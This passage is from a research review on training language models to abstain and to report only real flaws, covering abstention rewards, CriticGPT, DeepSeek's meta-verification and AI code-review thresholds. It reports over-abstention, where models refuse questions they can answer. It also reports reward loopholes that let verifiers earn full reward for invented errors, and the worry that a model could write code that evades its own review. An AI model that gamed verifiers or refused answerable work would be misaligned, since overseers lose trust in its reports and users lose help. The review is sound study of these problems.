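| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
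| Abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by 1.1 points. Raising it again, to +0.5, reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points but correct ones by 6.1 points.

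Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they score the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the people using the model, the version trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as an adjustable setting that trades accuracy against errors, which fits these figures better than a single best value does.

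*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 also imply a threshold for answering. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the model should answer whenever p is above 50%. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. A reviewer trained with these rewards could report findings that are only slightly more likely to be real than not.

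A larger penalty raises the threshold, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty trains only one threshold, so a hospital and a hobbyist who need different thresholds would need different models. Kalai and colleagues hoped that a single model could serve everyone if the prompt stated the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this by drawing a random threshold t for each training question, stating it in the prompt and penalizing each error by t/(1 − t). The model made fewer errors as training went on, but its ratio of right to wrong answers hardly depended on the t in the prompt.

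Models without such training do not follow stated thresholds closely either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, and other work in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. The wording of a request seems to affect abstentions much as it affects false alarms.

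### Models that abstain too often

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain on questions that it used to answer correctly. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case with R-Tuning, an older fine-tuning method that they used for comparison. R-Tuning samples many answers to each training question (256 in their version) and, if none is correct, trains the model to answer "I don't know". They used it to train a model on factual questions, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. Afterward, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

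Three-valued rewards do not always work so well. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same rewards and tested it on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Abstentions rose from 32.5% to 83.0%, and correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

They trace this "abstention trap" to hard questions early in training. Suppose the model tries a question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. The average reward is −0.75, so both abstentions are above average and the algorithm reinforces them. No correct answer in the group earns a higher reward. If such groups dominate, the model can learn to abstain before it discovers what it could answer. Once it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

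A reviewing model could have the same problem with flaws it cannot yet find. Under the payoffs in the table above, a wrong finding and a null report both lose 3 points on a flawed item, so the algorithm would reinforce abstention. If a mistaken null report carried no penalty, the algorithm would reinforce null reports as well, and the model would learn to report no findings on the hardest items.

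Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, show that a model can quickly learn to stop answering questions it could get right. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering an easy question fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer the easy questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

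To find the cause, they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. The hard questions had taught it to abstain, and it began abstaining on easy questions too because it used the same internal features to decide whether to answer either kind. With the hard questions included, it soon answered so rarely that it almost never received the rewards that would have corrected it. Training also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that this penalty weakens at the same time as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, collapsed just as fast in a single run and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

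A high abstention rate is not always a mistake, however. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B trained with the three-valued reward gave 34.9% correct answers, 11.5% wrong ones and 53.6% abstentions. With KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, the figures were 42.7%, 16.7% and 40.6%. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, KARL scores higher, by 26.0 to 23.4. If an error loses three, the three-valued reward scores higher, by 0.4 to −7.4. The GSM8K result is bad under either penalty, because the model abstained on problems that it could mostly solve.

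### Ways to limit over-abstention

Several of the remedies make the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model could have answered. In KARL, if at least one answer in a group of sampled answers is correct, abstaining is penalized as much as an error. If none is correct, abstaining receives a full point. In the first stage of training, KARL also uses a plain right-or-wrong reward on part of the data, so groups in that part with only errors and abstentions provide no training signal. This gives the model time to improve its answers before it learns when to withhold them.

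Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, gradually varies the reward for abstaining from +1 when every attempt at the question fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. It beat the fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets, but each result comes from a single training run. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method for models that search for information. The method also bases the reward for abstaining on the question's difficulty, and lowers that reward for all questions when the model's overall refusal rate is too high.

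Che and colleagues go further and propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must always answer and state its confidence, and people apply a confidence threshold only when they use the model. One part of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The other part, the Brier score, depends on how close the stated confidence is to 1 if the answer is correct, or to 0 if it is wrong.

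The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence earns 0.76 points on average, but it could earn a full point by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues show that giving correctness a weight above 1 removes this incentive.

With this reward, the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers used a simple classifier to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model to state it in words, so it is unclear whether written confidence would work as well.

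This approach suits reviewing better than a fixed penalty does. A reviewing model would give each item a probability of being flawed, and its users would set the threshold for showing a finding. They could set different thresholds for a hospital and a hobby project, and adjust them when the base rate of flaws changes.

### What happens inside a model that should abstain

Che and colleagues' classifier works only if the model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer will be right. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something similar for questions that have no answer. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using both questions about the unknowable and passages that lacked the information needed to answer.

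Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible beginning. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score for a beginning that leads to an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score for any other beginning. A positive difference indicates that the model will answer, and the sign of the difference matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The difference was lower on average for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

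To find which parts of a model produce this difference, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP sublayer, the main components of a language model. They then searched for components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close, or closed under pressure to open. A median of 5.2% of components qualified. Those that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining tended to act in later layers, and their effect was often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the components that favour answering almost eliminated needless abstentions. The models still answered some unanswerable questions however far the researchers amplified the components that favour abstaining.

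Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier on the activity of these components to decide whether to answer or abstain. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points higher than with the models' own scores. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions, so the improvement did not come from abstaining more. The models evidently contained information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes recognised that a bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway.

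An unanswerable question differs from a bug-free program, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study false findings. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles are more like reviewing. Some models in that study had also learned to give the unchecked answer almost every time, but a simple classifier fitted before the training could still recover the correct verdict from their internal activity.

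## How can a model be trained to list only problems that exist?

Rewarding a model for reporting no findings on clean items teaches it when to report a problem, but not which problem to report. To teach that, a developer has to check each finding, and no program can directly check findings written as comments in ordinary English. OpenAI first tried having people check them.

### A critic trained on human ratings

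*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes passages of the code and attaches a comment to each. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI also asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

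Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they knew about one bug in the code, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. But knowing about that bug only helped contractors check whether a critique had caught it. For every other comment, they had to work out whether the problem existed, which is hard when the claim is obscure. A convincing invented bug could therefore go unpenalized.

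Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had introduced on its own. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and raised fewer nitpicks than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques. But it produced more of both than human reviewers did, and McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high".

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who read its critique found a fault that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. In the other 76% of cases,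 the reported problem was invented, too minor to matter, or unconvincing to the reviewer.

Critiques with more comments catch more bugs and also contain more invented ones. OpenAI used a search to adjust this balance after training. The search program forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the code, then samples four possible continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to quote another passage, and samples four continuations of each. After three rounds of this, it has 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of

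reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose one critique highlights two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another highlights five and scores 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the program picks the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one.

OpenAI tried four modifiers, which gave CriticGPT an average of two to five highlights. Longer critiques were more complete but contained more invented bugs and nitpicks, and McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would be best for training other models. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. They did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting, catching about as many bugs with fewer false ones.

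The search has no natural way to report "no findings", because it makes the critic quote a passage before indicating whether anything is wrong. That is reasonable for code that almost always has a bug, as most of the training code did, but it would work poorly on a sound codebase.

### The loophole in rewarding scores

Mathematical proofs allow stricter checking, because an expert can usually tell whether a step follows. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model, called a verifier, to review proofs. Without access to a correct solution, the verifier lists any issues it finds and then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap.

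The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had another DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The first version of the reward was

format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|),

where "format" is 1 if the response contains certain set phrases and a score, and 0 if it does not. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore earns 0.5.

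The issues on the list have no effect on this reward. Suppose step 6 of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the expert scored the proof 0. One review lists the error in step 6 and gives a score of 0. A second omits that error, lists a nonexistent mistake in step 2 and also gives 0. Both earn full reward. A third lists the real error but calls it minor and gives 0.5, so it earns half as much as the second. If GRPO compared these three reviews, it would reinforce the one with the nonexistent mistake as strongly as the first.

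This loophole exists mainly with flawed proofs. If the verifier invents an error in a flawless proof and lowers its score to match, it loses half or all of the reward. It could avoid the loss only by listing an error and still giving a score of 1, which breaks the scoring rules.

### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which checks whether the issues the verifier names exist and justify its score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reviews, and DeepSeek trained another model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce their grades. A review gets 0 if none of its issues is real and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score does not fit the issues. The new reward is the old one multiplied by this grade. The table shows the effect if the meta-verifier grades correctly.

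| Expert's score | Verifier's review | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names the fatal error, scores 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Names the fatal error and an invented one, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Names only an invented error, scores 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Reports no issues, scores 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Reports no issues, scores 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Reports no issues, scores 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Names an invented minor error, scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

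The meta-verifier does not penalise missed flaws, because its instructions require it to accept the analysis in any review that reports no issues, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score term penalises a review for wrongly reporting no issues, and if the proof has minor errors, that review still receives half the reward.

The new reward makes it riskier to report a minor error. Suppose the verifier suspects one minor error, which is real with probability q, and is sure that the rest of the proof is sound. A null report earns 1 − 0.5q on average under either reward. Reporting the error earns an average of 0.5 + 0.5q under the old reward and q under the new one. The verifier should therefore report the error when q is above 1/2 under the old reward, but only when q is above 2/3 under the new one. For a suspected fatal error, the threshold is 1/2 under both rewards.

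The grading rules also allow a verdict without a finding. If a review gives a proof 0 but lists no issue, the score does not fit the list, so the grade should be 0.5. Suppose a verifier assigns a probability of 100% to a proof having a fatal error, but only 40% to its best guess at where the error is. Naming that location would earn 0.4 on average. Giving a low score and reporting that it cannot locate the error would earn more, 0.5, provided that the meta-verifier applies the rules as written.

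With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores matched the experts' as well as before. This is good evidence that meta-verification changed the reviews, but weaker evidence that it made them more truthful. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the quality grades, so a verifier that had learned to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes would also have received higher grades. Reviews that list no issues also pass the meta-verifier's check of the issues automatically, so reporting fewer issues could raise the average. A large shift of that kind is unlikely, because the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

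A more informative test would count invented and missed errors separately against an expert's list. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this by measuring the average number of invented errors per proof and the share of flawed proofs in which the verifier flags every true error.

### Labelling proofs without experts

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling, reasoning that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one.

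Suppose the verifier reviews a proof 16 times. Twelve reviews report no issues, and four report a fatal gap and give a score of 0. The meta-verifier reads each of those four reviews several times and confirms a review if most of the readings support the reported issues. If enough of the four are confirmed, the proof gets a label of 0. If none are confirmed, it gets a label of 1, meaning correct. If some are confirmed, but not enough, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

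Repeated reviews help when the verifier detects an error only some of the time. If it detects an error in 20% of attempts, the chance that 16 independent attempts all miss it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, more attempts make no difference. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier loses reward if it finds the error, so training can reinforce the failure to detect it.

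*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of models sharing an error. It describes a system they built for NVIDIA that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's internal verifiers estimated that its six proofs were worth about 32 points out of 42, and a separate jury of models gave the same estimate rather than correcting it. The official graders gave the proofs 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the graders awarded one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a "shared blind spot".

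### Rewarding honest self-review

DeepSeek also wanted its proof-writing model to review its own proofs. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it with the reward

format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-review score).

The verifier scores the proof. The self-review score is high if the model's own score for the proof is close to the verifier's and the issues it lists are real. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct proof that it calls correct. For a fatally flawed proof, it gets 0.24 if it names the error and scores the proof 0, and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct. For a proof with a minor error, it gets 0.62 if it admits the error and 0.50 if it claims that the proof is perfect.

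A correct proof earns a reward of at least 0.76 regardless of its self-review, so the model gains most by finding and fixing its errors. Admitting errors it cannot fix earns less but still increases its reward. However, the honesty score depends on whether the self-review agrees with the verifier's assessment. If the verifier misses a flaw, the model earns full reward for both the flawed proof and a self-review that reports no problems.

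To test the self-reviews, Shao and colleagues had the model make 32 separate attempts at each problem in an Olympiad-level set. The proofs it scored highest were better than its average proof, though DeepSeek's verifier again graded them. When the model could not fully solve a competition problem, it typically identified the real issues in its proof.

Moshkov and colleagues copied most of DeepSeek's reward but dropped the self-review part. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold with separate models checking its proofs, so self-review is evidently not necessary for writing good proofs. They did not compare versions with and without self-review, so their result doesn't show how much it improves honesty.

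### Comparing findings with experts' notes

A meta-verifier makes fewer mistakes if it can consult an answer key. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians annotated 888 proofs written by models, marking the first fatal error and any minor errors before it, and explaining what was wrong. A reviewing model then judged the same proofs, and a meta-verifier compared its findings with the mathematicians' notes. A finding counted only if it identified the right step and gave essentially the right reason. The meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had a harder task because it had to decide whether an issue existed without such notes.

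Models often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 73.3% on rejecting invalid proofs when graded only on its verdicts, and 55.1% when graded on its reasons too. The average drop across 11 models was 12.3 points.

GPT-5.5 raised a different kind of false alarm. In 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected, it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious error. The omission may well have existed, but the model was wrong to judge that it mattered. Checking only whether the reported pattern existed would therefore often have approved these findings. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also checks whether the issues justify the score, which should catch some of them.

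Kong and colleagues used the same comparison as a reward to train their own verifier. A wrong verdict scores 0 and a correct null report scores 1. When the verifier rightly rejects a proof, it scores 1 for a complete and accurate list of errors, 0.75 for a list that includes the main error but has some gaps or minor false claims, and 0.5 for poor or mistaken reasons.

An invented error on a flawed proof still earns half the reward, so the incentive to invent errors is smaller but remains. Under this scheme, a verifier that is certain a proof is flawed, but only 40% sure where the error is, should always name its best guess, though not under DeepSeek's rules.

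Kong and colleagues used 94 held-out proofs to measure the effect of each part of their training. In the table, the second and third rows are alternative rewards, and each later row adds one change to the row above it.

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
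| More annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| More correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight readings, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the reasons also improved the verdicts by 4.8 points, though on 94 proofs that is a difference of only a few proofs. False alarms became more common, with the verifier wrongly rejecting about 24% of valid proofs before training and 34% after training with the better reward. Adding mostly flawed proofs to the training data raised this rate to 43%, and adding about 1,200 correct ones lowered it to 19%.

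Models produced the correct proofs by revising flawed ones using the experts' suggestions, and Kong and colleagues kept the revisions that two strong models accepted. The result suggests that a developer needs both a reward for accurate reasons and a good supply of clean items.

### Checking locations by rule

For images, a simple calculation can replace the meta-verifier. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an image matches a written description. If it does not, the model must draw a box around the part that is wrong. The reward for the box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A model cannot succeed by marking everything, because a box around the whole image earns only 0.1 if the error fills a tenth of the image.

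Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with a reward for written explanations, in which a small language model judged whether each explanation matched a reference. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged images correctly 65.4% of the time before training, 67.1% after training with boxes and 67.0% after training with explanations. The rule was about a thousand times faster to compute than the explanation reward. It also uses no judge that persuasive writing could fool, but it checks only where the problem is. A model that boxed the correct hand but mistook extra fingers for missing ones would still earn full reward.

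Like DeepSeek's scheme, the first version multiplied the verdict reward by the finding reward for incorrect images. A model that usually gets the verdict wrong then rarely earns anything for a well-placed box, so it learns little about locating errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the training into two tasks. In the first, the model judged a set of images, half of them correct, and was rewarded for its verdicts. In the second, it saw copies of the incorrect images and was rewarded only for its boxes.

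Splitting the tasks raised accuracy slightly, from 67.1% to 68.0%, but accuracy on mazes fell from 45.8% to 38.0%. The trained model also became slightly better at locating described objects in ordinary photographs. But separating the rewards loses some of the protection that multiplying them provides, because a correct verdict earns full reward even if the model couldn't locate the error.

### Fields without graded proofs

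Most fields do not have thousands of expert-graded examples. In code, a developer can instead plant bugs and record where they are. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train models to repair programs.

The researchers first trained a model with 4 billion weights in the usual way, by rewarding it whenever the repaired program passed its tests. Every program in the training set had a bug. They then asked the model to fix 1,512 correct programs. The share it left unchanged fell from 30.6% before training to 19.3% afterward. This supports Gloaguen and colleagues' suspicion that reinforcement learning makes coding models change code too readily.

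Zhan and colleagues then added a reward for precise edits. A program checks whether the model's edit repairs the planted bug and measures what share of the changed lines were necessary. If a model changes ten lines to fix a bug that needed one, the edit's precision is about 10%. Passing the tests counts for two thirds of the reward, and a score that combines the edit's precision and recall counts for the rest. The ten-line repair gets a reward of about 0.73, while a one-line repair gets 1.

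With this reward, the model left 48.0% of correct programs unchanged while repairing about as many buggy ones as before. It never saw a correct program in training, so a lack of clean examples cannot be the only cause of needless edits, and what the reward measures also matters. The model still changed more than half of the correct programs and broke 13.5% of them.

A developer can also check findings about code by running it, as Bottman and Oblomkov did when they rewarded a bug report only if the function failed on the model's input. To test whether the check itself mattered or only the average reward, they replaced the check with a lottery in some of their logic-puzzle experiments. The lottery rewarded the answer "does not follow" at random, as often as the model's evidence would have passed the check at the start of training. With a reward slightly below break-even, all four runs with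 the real check recovered from an early decline and ended with 68% to 85% correct verdicts on puzzles where the conclusion did not follow. All four lottery runs collapsed into giving the other answer. Better evidence raised the expected reward only under the real check, so only there did the model have a reason to improve it.

Where nobody can run a test, the remaining option is to compare a model's findings with people's. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that read two answers to a question, criticise them and choose the better one. With only two choices, a model can easily pick the right answer for a bad reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's criticism was flawed in 26% of the cases where its choice was right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%.

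The researchers then tested whether models could grade such criticism. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time on its own and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a person's. The smaller GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. The sample is small and these models are now old, but the differences seem large enough to warrant caution about using an unaided model as a meta-verifier in fields where quality is partly a matter of taste.

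People cannot write critiques for every training example, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the comparison scores where no human critique existed. When they left this model fixed, it became less accurate as the reviewing model's critiques changed during training. It stayed accurate when they kept updating it on the examples that had human critiques. A developer who adopts meta-verification outside mathematics will therefore probably need new human judgments throughout training.

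Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding good reasons when the verdict was wrong lowered average accuracy from 64.8% to 62.8%. The gain that Zhang and colleagues got from separating the two rewards is consistent with this, because their model practised locating errors only in images known to contain one and so never earned a reward for explaining a mistaken verdict.

All of these answer keys are incomplete. Under Kong and colleagues' rules, a finding about a step the experts did not mark usually counts as false, even if the experts overlooked a real error there. Planted bugs cause a similar problem because they are not a representative sample of real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs their contractors inserted.

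## How should a model decide which possible problems to raise?

A model trained to list only real problems will still suspect some that it cannot confirm, and it has to decide which of those are worth a person's time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that programmers bypass a checker that is slow or noisy. OpenAI therefore built its code reviewer to favour precision, accepting slightly lower recall so that people would trust its comments.

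### When a finding is worth raising

Their rule compares what a finding is likely to save with what it is likely to cost. The reviewer should raise it when

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of human checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The benefit of reporting a real bug is avoiding the harm it would have caused if the reviewer had kept quiet. The programmer has to spend time checking the report whether or not the bug is real. A false alarm can also do further damage, such as causing a needless edit or reducing trust in the next comment.

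Call the probability that the finding is correct p, the cost saved S, the cost of checking V and the cost of a false alarm F. The rule becomes pS > V + (1 − p)F. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the reviewer should raise the finding when

p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F).

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10. Raising a finding then saves time on average if the chance that it is correct is above 15/70, or about 21%. A finding that is 30% likely to be correct saves 18 − 5 − 7 = 6 minutes on average, while one that is 10% likely to be correct loses 8.

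Trębacz and colleagues publish no values for these costs, so the figures here are illustrative. The table shows how the threshold moves when one cost changes.

| Situation | Saved (minutes) | Checking | False alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| The same bug, if tests would catch it half the time anyway | 30 | 5 | 10 | 38% |
| The same bug, with a demonstration that takes a minute to run | 60 | 1 | 10 | 16% |
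| Typo in a code comment | 2 | 5 | 10 | Never worth raising |
| Bug that would cost 100 hours | 6,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.25% |

The typo isn't worth raising even if the model is certain of it, because checking the finding takes more time than fixing the typo would ever save. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a personal research notebook.

If a missed problem would be catastrophic, the model should, under this rule, raise suspicions that have only one chance in 400 of being right. Each is worth checking on its own, but after 300 false alarms a programmer will read the next warning less carefully. Counting the same amount of time lost for every false alarm leaves this out. Suppose each false alarm made the programmer one percentage point more likely to ignore a later warning about a real disaster. It would then waste another 60 minutes on average, and the threshold would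 rise from 0.25% to about 1.2%. That is still very low, so a model that inspects the controls of a power station should report findings that are much less certain than those reported by a model that inspects a website.

For ordinary bugs, a 21% threshold hardly favours precision, since it admits findings that are nearly four times as likely to be wrong as right. To justify an 80% threshold with the same savings and checking time, a false alarm would have to do as much harm as losing 215 minutes. A developer who insists on high precision is therefore assuming either that false alarms do a lot of damage, presumably through lost trust, or that most bugs do little harm. That assumption may well be right for a tool that comments on every change. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance "an opinionated guess" and let teams adjust it with written instructions for a whole project or one package.

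Cloudflare's search for security vulnerabilities deliberately over-reports, but its everyday code reviewer, described in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), is designed to report few problems. Up to seven specialised agents examine each change, and the security agent's instructions list things not to flag, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions. A coordinating model then drops speculative findings and nitpicks, reading the code itself when it is unsure. Over 30 days, the system averaged about 1.2 findings per review, which Cloudflare calls "deliberately low". Cloudflare doesn't say how many real problems the coordinating model dropped.

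A threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Trębacz and colleagues found that letting the reviewer think longer mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms, although a little thinking was enough to catch many of the serious bugs. They tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, so they couldn't tell whether any new findings were correct.

### What programmers do with the comments

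OpenAI's reviewer leaves comments on 36% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

More than half the comments may be right, because some correct comments lead to no change. The code's author may postpone the work, consider the problem too small or wrongly believe the comment is mistaken. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same project, Trębacz recalls rejecting comments on her own old code and discovering only after an hour's investigation that the model was right. OpenAI had also hired experienced engineers to judge the comments, but they found this hard for code they didn't maintain.

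Trębacz's hour also matters for the cost rule. If checking a finding takes 60 minutes and the bug would have wasted 60 minutes, raising the finding saves no time, even when it is certainly correct.

In other cases, an author changes the code even though the comment was wrong, perhaps because complying is quicker than arguing. OpenAI notes that authors often make the change with Codex's help, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents tend to edit code that needs no editing. One model could therefore raise a false alarm, another could edit the code in response, and the false alarm would count as a success.

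A change to the code also doesn't show that the programmer fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The programmer first reformats the line, which fixes nothing, then blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through. A rule that treats a review comment as resolved once the line has changed would count the reformatting as a fix.

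Alenezi tested such a rule on artificial revision histories containing 441 problems. When a version still contained a problem, the rule marked the problem as resolved 72.9% of the time. He built the histories to include partial repairs and repairs that later came undone, so this figure doesn't show how often the rule fails in ordinary projects.

A change can also be a poor one. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. The code grew more in size and complexity after they adopted an AI suggestion than after they adopted a human one. Sometimes a correct fix needs extra code, but a reviewer trained to maximise adoption could learn to suggest additions that are easy to accept and do little good.

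Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* instead reports how often the company's engineers mark a finding as incorrect, which is less than 1% of the time. The two companies' reviewers are different systems, but the difference in measures alone could produce most of the gap between their figures. OpenAI's measure counts a comment as correct only if somebody changes the code in response, so a comment that a programmer ignores lowers its figure. Anthropic's measure treats the same comment as correct because nobody objected to it. The true precision of either reviewer probably lies between what the two methods would show.

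The gap between 46% for Codex's code and 53% for people's code is also hard to interpret. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so OpenAI worries that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's results on Codex's code and on people's code, and consider them similar enough to be reassuring. But the lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the comments were worse, or that people cared less about code they hadn't written. Neither percentage accounts for bugs that the reviewer misses.

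### Why OpenAI uses a more sensitive checker in training

When OpenAI trains models to write code, automated checks help decide the reward. These checks catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for them to be over-sensitive. No programmer reads their findings, so people spend almost no time checking them, and a false alarm can't annoy anyone. Under the cost rule, if checking took no time and a false alarm were as bad as losing one minute, the threshold for raising a 60-minute bug would be under 2%.

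The training checker can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer wanted. A deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications and conventions that vary between projects. If it treats its guess about what the programmer intended as a requirement, it will object to sound code, which is one of the most common errors Jin and Chen found.

False alarms in training still do some harm, because a model penalised for correct code that merely looks suspicious learns to avoid writing such code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may produce overly cautious or stylised work. OpenAI therefore trains the user-facing reviewer as a separate task, and monitors how well that reviewer grades Codex's code.

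### A second check for radiology reports

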